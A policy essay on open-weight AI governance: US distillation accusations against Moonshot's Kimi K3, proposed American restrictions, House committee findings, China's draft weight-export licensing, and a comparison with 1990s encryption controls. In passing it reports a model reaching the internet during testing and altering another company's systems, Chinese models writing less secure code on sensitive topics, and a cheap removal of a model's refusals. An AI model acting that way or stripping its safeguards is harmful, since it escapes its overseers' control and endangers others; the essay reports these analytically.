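On 22 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, to develop K3.

Distilling a closed model means training a new model on its answers, without access to its weights. This saves computing power because the older model can already produce good answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Kratsios called that legitimate and objected only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In practice, the administration seemed to object to fake accounts, evasion of access limits and breaches of a provider's terms.

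American companies had made similar accusations before. In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why providers find distillation hard to detect.

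Moonshot denied copying. The day before Kratsios's post, when rumours were already circulating, its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports the company's claim that these changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻) reports that, after the post, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

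Neither reply rules out distillation. Anthropic first released Fable on 9 June, kept it available for three days, and restored it on 1 July, so Moonshot could have had about 18 days of access. That is far too little time to train such a large model from scratch, but it may have been enough to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training. A model with a new architecture can also still be trained on another model's answers. But even Ball, who criticised the release, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

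Kratsios offered little public evidence for his accusation, as several researchers told Shen (2026) for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

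The government gave more detail on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese developers. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train K3 and the earlier Kimi K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the methods listed in the advisory, such as spreading requests across many accounts and routing them through resellers to hide who sent them. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

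The advisory makes it more likely that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers, although outsiders can't check this without the providers' records. The advisory's claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is harder to accept. The agencies counted billions of tokens across the six companies, while a single large model trains on trillions. A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, but it doesn't replace the rest of the training data.

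Better detection by American providers would address distillation more directly than any rule about weights. Kratsios had argued in an April memo that distilled models might not keep their abilities over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If providers stopped distillation, Chinese open models would probably fall further behind, and a ban on publishing American weights could gain more time than it would now.

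### What the administration considered

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles debated how far to intervene. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use.

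The measures would have very different effects on an American software company that has downloaded K3 and runs it on servers rented from an American cloud provider.

Bessent said Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole technology through distillation. A listing requires a licence to send items subject to the Export Administration Regulations to the listed organisation. An American company that only receives a file from Moonshot would not need one, so Axios is wrong to write that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Hugging Face, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in when Zhipu was already on the list.

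A listing would affect Moonshot more. American suppliers would need licences to send it chips, unpublished software or technical help, which might slow work on its next model. The software company would also need a licence to send Moonshot a privately improved version of K3. Cautious legal departments might avoid a listed developer's models for reputational reasons, though the law would not require them to.

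Sanctions could go further because they restrict dealings in both directions. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay it, sign contracts with it or use its paid online service. That would matter for some new Chinese models because, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, their licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that had downloaded a model for free would have no payments to stop, but the Treasury might argue that using the model under Moonshot's licence was itself a forbidden dealing. The company could reply that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which generally protects exports of information from such bans, protects imports of it too, though it is unsettled whether weights count as information under that law.

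**Limits on cloud companies.** A ban on doing business with Moonshot could bar American cloud companies from renting it computing power, which would hurt Moonshot but not its American users. It could also bar them from offering Moonshot's models to their customers. This second restriction would be the most effective of these measures against K3. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a server full of expensive chips, and most companies would rather rent one. The restriction would affect smaller Chinese models much less.

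Commerce can restrict technology coming into the country under a 2019 executive order, which lets it prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from suppliers controlled by a foreign adversary. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The order covers using such technology as well as buying it, so it could in principle apply to a free download. But the order is based on the same emergency law as most sanctions and would face the same argument about information. Officials would also struggle to find a model that somebody had retrained and renamed.

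According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the administration considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. The President can't ordinarily create a new right to sue by executive order, so the government would probably have had to use an existing law to make accepting liability a condition of permission to host the models. Nobody can be certain that a large model has no hidden flaws. Big cloud providers might have accepted that risk and charged customers for it, but smaller hosts would probably have dropped the models.

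The government's legal authority is strongest over its own purchases. Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that the Pentagon already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton (2026) wanted to extend the bar to more Chinese models and to all federal contractors. A software company that uses K3 and has federal customers would then have to replace the model or maintain a separate product without it. Other companies could keep using K3.

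The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office also considered advising companies not to use Chinese models. This would require no new legal power and might persuade a bank or a power company, but a start-up trying to cut costs could ignore the advice.

### The companies on each side

After an outcry from the technology industry, the administration shelved the idea of restrictions and focused on making American models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect tough measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

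OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Both sell access to closed models and were planning to list their shares. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would persuade the White House to impose restrictions and secure their own market position. These four companies had commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so cheap open models help its business. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

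On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and its allies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It argues that open weights let companies use AI without paying the highest prices for every task, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. It accepts that developers can't recall released weights, but says that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models. It asks the government to pursue unlawful extraction through distillation without restricting distillation itself, which is a common technique. The letter doesn't mention China, although Chinese models had prompted the dispute.

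The argument about cost and control is convincing for ordinary business uses, but the one about safety is weaker. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", an approach with the same problem that NTIA had found with waiting for evidence.

The letter started with 25 signatories and had 77 by the time of PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. OpenAI later joined them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI told the New York Times that both open and closed models had a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

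Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. He also worried about cyber and biological attacks, for which open weights might carry more risk than closed ones. But he argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

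Amodei proposed three other measures for the United States: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Amodei doubted the open letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

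This position is consistent with the reports of lobbying, since a company can seek sanctions on rivals that copy its models without wanting to ban all open weights. Amodei is right that banning American businesses from using the models would do little to stop attackers. But the post does not address hidden flaws or commercial dependence, which are dangers because legitimate businesses use the models. Mandatory testing could also lead to restrictions, because a test matters only if failing it has consequences.

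### The August framework and the case for equal review

The voluntary review framework that the White House settled in August leaves out open models and explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release.

The omission made little difference to Moonshot but more to American developers. The review depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as K3. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, warned that the framework could help Chinese open-source companies.

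MacCarthy agrees with Nvidia's side that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but argues that the campaign went too far if it won open models an exemption from safety review. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a tester's mistake during cybersecurity testing and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test the new version less thoroughly because more people will be able to run it.

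MacCarthy also thinks the government could enforce a ban on models that fail, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Such a ban would probably stop most businesses and many casual users. It would be less effective against a capable group, which could download the file from a Chinese site and run a smaller model on its own machines. MacCarthy recognises that services outside American jurisdiction are the main difficulty and wants Washington to seek China's cooperation. To gain leverage, the United States would require every model to comply with safety rules before entering its market. That would give Moonshot some reason to comply, since it sells access to K3 as well as giving the weights away.

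### The House committees' findings

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month inquiry into how American companies acquire Chinese models and whether those companies have a good American alternative (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

The evidence that companies use Chinese models is strong because it comes from the companies themselves. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a way the company called "non-trivial".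 DoorDash counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000.

Nobody knows how typical these companies are. The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading website for open models over the previous year. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives the same figure but cautions that downloads don't necessarily lead to products or revenue. Spending is an even poorer measure of use, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing.

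The evidence on whether American companies depend on Chinese models is mixed. The chairs compared the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace that equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing these models would be much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. But the chairs are right that models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product.

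There is better evidence that China wants to create dependence. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds help developers absorb heavy losses. Some developers are tightening their commercial terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Companies that rely on these models might therefore have to pay for the next version or do without it.

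On hidden behaviour, the committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Cotton made the related claim that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users. Results like these justify careful testing, but they don't show that anyone introduced the weakness on purpose, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could also make it behave erratically when they come up. The common fear that using these models will send data to China is easier to dismiss. The committees accepted that running a model on American servers substantially reduces that risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

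The committees also found that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They described a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but they come from criminals, and an American company such as Airbnb would not have prevented the break-ins by choosing a different model for customer support.

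### The recommendations and the bills in Congress

The House report makes 12 recommendations. It proposes barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. It also calls for systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list. The chairs also want to penalise illicit distillation and scrutinise American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories. Forbes put those sales at about $500 million a year.

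These proposals are much better targeted than an Entity List designation because they apply to American buyers, whom the government can regulate, and are strictest where a hidden flaw would do the most damage. The bill of materials should probably come first, because a contractor can't comply with a ban on Chinese models without knowing which products contain them.

The chairs' most ambitious proposal is a national programme to build American open-weight models. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open model placed tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Warnings may have little effect until American models become more competitive. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said that companies would always ignore security in pursuit of lower costs. An American programme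 would address dependence on Chinese models but not misuse, because it would add to the supply of weights that anyone can download.

Congress has moved in a similar direction. A bill that advanced in early September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill is far milder than Senator Hawley's 2025 proposal, which could have made downloading a Chinese model a crime. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

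## China's draft licensing of large model weights

American law can limit what Americans do with Chinese models, but only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed requiring a licence to publish the weights of the largest and strongest models. It also promised to grant those licences automatically, so the proposal would change less than it appears to.

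### Why Beijing favoured open release

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. According to the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Publishing weights partly makes up for this shortage, because developers in other countries then improve the models at their own expense. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Many are probably minor variations from which Alibaba learned nothing, so counting them all overstates the benefit.

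Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their products directly to a leading model once they have its weights. They need the help; Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

The government also has security reasons for wanting open models. Ministries, banks and military units can run them offline on secret data. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but the company that ran it could still cut off the user's access.

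Abroad, China presents its open models as a gift to developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries adopting the models will also accept the technical standards that come with them. Zhang and a co-author also point out that American law treats an upload to Hugging Face as publication, which makes it hard for the US government to block the spread of Chinese weights.

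Some companies had their own commercial reasons for releasing weights. Zhipu's main model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded Zhipu's managers that giving away weights could attract paying customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that American customers would not accept an online service from a Chinese company. Other companies disagreed about the business case. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of some of its best models.

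### What changed in 2026

At a May roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic models, but frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban the publication of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

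A senior engineer at Zhipu told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them on a threatening scale and the United States already has better models. The engineer underestimates small groups, which can rent a server for a few hours.

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, compared this with the US directive against Anthropic in June and linked it to Beijing's worries about hacking. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the controls might cover closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Later that month, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*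 described talks between the Commerce Ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their weights. Foreign customers would still have had online access to the models.

Even so, the government let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 that month. *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), an article in the Science Ministry's newspaper 科技日报, celebrated K3 as the world's largest open-source model and a new step for Chinese AI.

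Beijing was also worried about losing companies. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. In the South Reviews magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) says the case played an important role in bringing about the new controls.

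### Announcement No. 48

China's Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. During an earlier revision, the ministry explained that companies can't export banned technologies and need a licence for restricted ones (商务部, 2025). They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract.

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce and Science Ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. The additions were only a draft, so they did not yet require anyone to get a licence.

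The announcement also created a temporary registration duty, which took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before exporting any technology on the draft list if it is selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, or passing into foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations. The company must state the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's copy of the ministry's published answers. The duty also covers exports already under way when it took effect.

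The registration form suits a sale much better than an open release. A developer that posts weights on a public website can't name everyone who will receive them, and the expected value may be zero.

### Which models the draft would restrict

According to 荣, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model, which presumably includes its weights, if the model met any one of these tests:

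- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order;
- it had at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranked among the ten most capable models in the world.

The compute test would probably catch few Chinese models. Many of the largest are mixture-of-experts models, so only a small share of their parameters counts towards training compute. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time. To reach the threshold, its developer would need this many training tokens:

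10^26 ÷ (6 × 50 × 10^9) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14

That is about 330 trillion tokens, roughly nine times as many as Alibaba used to train Qwen3. The parameter test counts all 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would restrict the model anyway.

A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a slightly smaller model, but a good one might still fall under the ranking test. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 荣 places it in the global top ten. The ranking test is the hardest to apply because leaderboards disagree and change from month to month. An unchanged model could become restricted if a better one dropped off the list, and could stop being restricted once enough rivals overtook it. BIS's 2025 rule on closed weights also depended on other developers' progress, but it used the best open model as its reference point.

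The draft sets separate rules for models trained on sensitive national data, whatever their size. It would ban exports of models that are trained on "core data" and provide services. Chinese law defines core data as data related to national security, the foundations of the economy and other vital public interests. The draft would restrict exports of those trained on "important data", a broader and less sensitive category. A small model trained on sensitive health records could therefore need a licence even if a much larger one trained on public websites did not.

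The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. The ministry did not say in its answers whether a general model that is good at hacking would fall under either entry. If such a model did, these entries could matter more for security than the tests of size and rank.

### How the draft treats open release

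The ministry would exempt from the controls any technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for an automatic licence. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the ministry as saying that companies could generally export as soon as they reported the release. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the exemption for past open releases and the automatic licences for future ones.

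Selling access to a restricted model through an API, website or app would not count as exporting its technology. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and the weights of a model offered online can stay in China. The ministry also exempted lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, although distributing these does send some weights abroad.

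Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. A company could get an automatic licence if it kept the model on its own foreign cloud, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control. The draft would also make it easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization to export models to each other for training and technology sharing.

The promise of automatic licences covers only restricted technologies. No licence is available for banned technologies, so a developer that trained a model on core data probably could not publish its weights. The ministry also mentioned only restricted models when it exempted online services, so it is unclear whether foreigners could use a model trained on core data through such a service.

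The meaning of "open source" could also cause disputes. DeepSeek released V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Many programmers would not apply "open source" to newer Chinese models whose licences restrict large commercial users. 荣 nevertheless expects the published version of Kimi K3 to escape the draft restrictions.

### Kimi K3 and a future model of the same size

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% above the draft's threshold. But its weights are already public, so the controls would not cover them. Moonshot would not need a licence to send them to a bank in France, for example.

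The exclusion would not cover weights that Moonshot had not published. If Moonshot retrained K3 for the French bank and wanted to install that version on the bank's servers, it would need an ordinary licence, because it would be exporting unpublished weights with more than 2 trillion parameters.

Now suppose Moonshot trains a successor of the same size, using no sensitive national data, after the catalogue takes effect. What it would need depends on how it wants to supply the model:

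| What Moonshot does | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an online service | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | An automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | A licence, possibly automatic |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign bank's servers | An ordinary licence |

The ministry could refuse to let one bank have the weights while automatically allowing Moonshot to release them to everyone. American law has the same oddity. The Chinese rule makes sense if the government mainly wants to keep Chinese companies and their technology from coming under foreign control, since a developer that releases its weights openly still has its staff and its next model in China. The rule makes little sense as protection against misuse, which was the first reason the ministry gave for the AI controls. The ministry warned that non-state groups could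 use such technology to attack critical systems, and a free download is the easiest way for them to get it.

With automatic licensing, the ministry would at least know that a release was coming. But if it granted the licence at once, it would have no time to test the model first.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

On 22 October, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. The evidence is better for MiniMax, which confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that the registration covered some recently released models and others the company expected to release. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters (Stan, 2026,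 *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*).

Announcement No. 48 requires a company to register but sets out no approval step, although Stan's headline makes registration sound like permission. Still, a Chinese company would be unlikely to go ahead if officials objected. MiniMax's filing shows that a company can register a model before releasing it, which gives officials advance notice that BIS lacks.

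It is less clear why MiniMax registered models it had already released, since the announcement excludes public technology. Perhaps it had offered them online without publishing the weights, wanted to license them abroad on other terms, or was just being cautious.

### A closing door or a filing system

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the draft as China's latest attempt to limit transfers of technology it considers vital to security and to its competition with the United States. 荣 similarly described a new stage in which China puts its "technological sovereignty" first.

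玉渊谭天 denied that China was closing the door. It pointed out that the ministry had given more detail on what it would not control than on what it would, and that officials had revised the draft after hearing from companies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cited analysts who expected international exchange to continue. Both outlets have reason to reassure foreign customers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) took the middle position that Beijing wanted to control how the technology leaves the country.

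For open weights, the draft currently looks much more like a filing system than a licensing system. The ministry's October explanation does not include the limits on foreign downloads that officials discussed in July. Moonshot also published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the registration duty took effect, despite the model's hacking ability. The draft does tighten controls on private transfers and foreign takeovers.

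The filing system could become stricter, though. The ministry said only that automatic licences would "basically" allow immediate export, and it could later stop offering them for the most dangerous models. Developers would then need ordinary licences to publish them. That would slow the supply of strong open models far more than an American ban could, and would also make an American ban more effective.

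The comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. Reports from late October still described the catalogue as a proposal, and it is unclear whether the ministries have adopted it since.

### Licensing the release or exempting the result

Both the Chinese draft and American law leave model weights outside export controls once the weights are public, but they differ on the act of publishing. Under the draft, the ministry treats an open release as an export that needs a licence, even if it grants the licence automatically, whereas BIS does not clearly control publication.

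The Chinese ministry could therefore block a release by refusing a licence, while BIS would probably have to change its rules first and defend them against a free speech challenge. A Chinese developer would have little chance of winning such a challenge.

So far the ministry has proposed using this power to track releases and has not said what would make it refuse one.

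## How the case for controlling weights compares with the case for controlling encryption

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would face two objections that China's ministries can largely ignore. Critics would point out that the United States tried to keep encryption software from foreigners in the 1990s and gave up. They would also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. Both objections depend on how closely weights resemble encryption software, and the resemblance is closer for some arguments than for others.

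| Point of comparison | Encryption in the 1990s | Open weights in 2026 | Better case for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Foreigners hide messages from American intelligence | People get help with cyberattacks or weapons | Weights |
| Who would cause it | Foreign governments, terrorists, smugglers | Criminals and small groups, as well as foreign armies | Weights |
| Defensive value | High for nearly every user | High for users who can find and repair flaws | Weights |
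| Foreign availability | Many foreign programs, but few in everyday software | Most of the leading open models are Chinese | Encryption |
| Cost of producing it | A skilled programmer's time | Often millions of dollars in computing | Weights |
| Ease of copying | Very easy | Easy, though the largest files take hours | Neither |
| Hardware needed | An ordinary computer | Anything from a phone to a server full of chips | Weights, for the largest models |
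| Commercial cost of control | Lost exports and weaker products at home | Fewer American open models and less influence abroad | Weights |
| Whether anyone can observe the harm | Mostly secret | Partly, through tests of the model | Weights |

The case for controlling weights is stronger than the case for controlling encryption in most rows of the table. But foreign availability can outweigh all the other rows, because a control that doesn't stop anyone from getting the item has no benefit to justify its drawbacks.

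### Harm and defence

The government controlled encryption because it wanted to keep reading other people's messages. Encryption could make a terrorist harder to catch, but it didn't help him build a bomb. A capable model can carry out part of an attack, such as finding a flaw in a browser and writing code to exploit it. Supporters of weight controls can therefore reply that encryption mainly protects its user, while a model can also help its user harm others.

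Both encryption and open models can be used for attack and defense. Criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom, and Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in at the company. But the two still differ greatly in how much they help attackers. A ransomware gang can get all the encryption it needs from ordinary software. Its main difficulty is getting into the hospital's network, and a model that is good at hacking helps with that.

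The two controls also differ in how much they reduce public safety. Export rules that limited browsers to 40-bit keys made law-abiding people easier for anyone to spy on. A ban on publishing a strong model's weights takes away a tool that defenders might have used, but it doesn't weaken anyone's existing defences. Many defenders could use a closed model instead, provided its safeguards don't wrongly block them as attackers.

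Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues against control. It says policymakers should preserve a mix of open and proprietary models, so that defensive tools can spread widely, and abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. It also argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This is true, but it partly supports closed models, because no such firm is involved when someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine.

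Wide access also helps defenders less than it appears to. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than the attackers have. Encryption involved no such race, because a sound program and a long key protected the user at once, no matter how many eavesdroppers had the same program.

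*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that an immediate ban is unnecessary. It addresses the risk that an AI system might seize power, and estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are safe, this lead gives people time to notice a danger and prepare for it. That is a big assumption, because the essay also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend.

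Outsiders can judge the danger of weights better than they could judge that of encryption. In the 1990s the intelligence agencies could not say publicly which messages they expected to lose the ability to read. Anyone with the hardware can test a published model, and governments have released their own test results. But these tests measure what a model can do, and actual harm is harder to count. Nobody keeps records of what a criminal does with a model on a private machine, so a count of reported incidents would probably make open models look safer than they are.

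### Making, copying and running the item

As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wrote the encryption program at the centre of his lawsuit. The program filled fewer than four pages, and a competent programmer abroad who knew the mathematics could write an equivalent without seeing the American version. Few people could independently build an equivalent of a leading model, because the computing for Llama 3.1 405B alone would cost over $130 million at the rental price assumed earlier for Meta's models.

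Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that adversaries can use openness to save years and billions of dollars in building systems such as DeepSeek's. "Billions" seems high for a single model, since DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the operations Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but it is more plausible if it includes years of research and failed experiments. Even if the figure is too high, weights are much more expensive to produce than what the encryption rules withheld. This is the best reason to think that a weight control could work where the encryption rules did not, at least against groups that can't afford to train a model.

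*The Open Weight Paradox* compares current policy, which restricts chips but not published weights, to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online. Published weights are closer to the factory's finished product, because someone who has them only needs to load a file rather than build a machine from a blueprint.

Copying is easy in both cases. Even Kimi K3's compressed weights, at about 1.4 terabytes, would take only about three hours to download over a connection of one gigabit per second:

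(1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 11,200 seconds

Exporting the material as a printed book, which once got around the encryption rules, would not work for large models' weights. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP left the United States legally in this form, and volunteers then scanned the pages. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so printing just one character for each, at 3,000 characters a page, would take more than 900 million pages.

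Encryption software ran on any computer, so once it was released, officials had nothing else to restrict. They can still restrict the hardware needed to run the largest AI models. This doesn't work for models small enough to run on a laptop, and developers keep making small models more capable.

The commercial costs fall on different companies too. Cremean warns that overzealous export controls can reduce American revenue abroad, disrupt supply chains and harm relations with allies. In the 1990s these costs gave most of the software industry a reason to oppose encryption controls. A ban on publishing weights would cost OpenAI and Anthropic little, since they make their money by selling access to closed models. It would also remove some of their free competition. The burden would fall on companies that publish models, build on them or sell the hardware to run them. A divided industry would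 probably put less pressure on the government to drop a bad rule.

### Whether encryption's history shows that weight controls must fail

William Reinsch, who helped relax the encryption rules, thinks strict American controls tend to push buyers towards foreign suppliers. The rules did slow the worldwide use of strong encryption for some years, and the government gave them up when the commercial and political harm from further delay had become too great. This history doesn't support the broader claim, made by some, that encryption proves governments can't control software at all.

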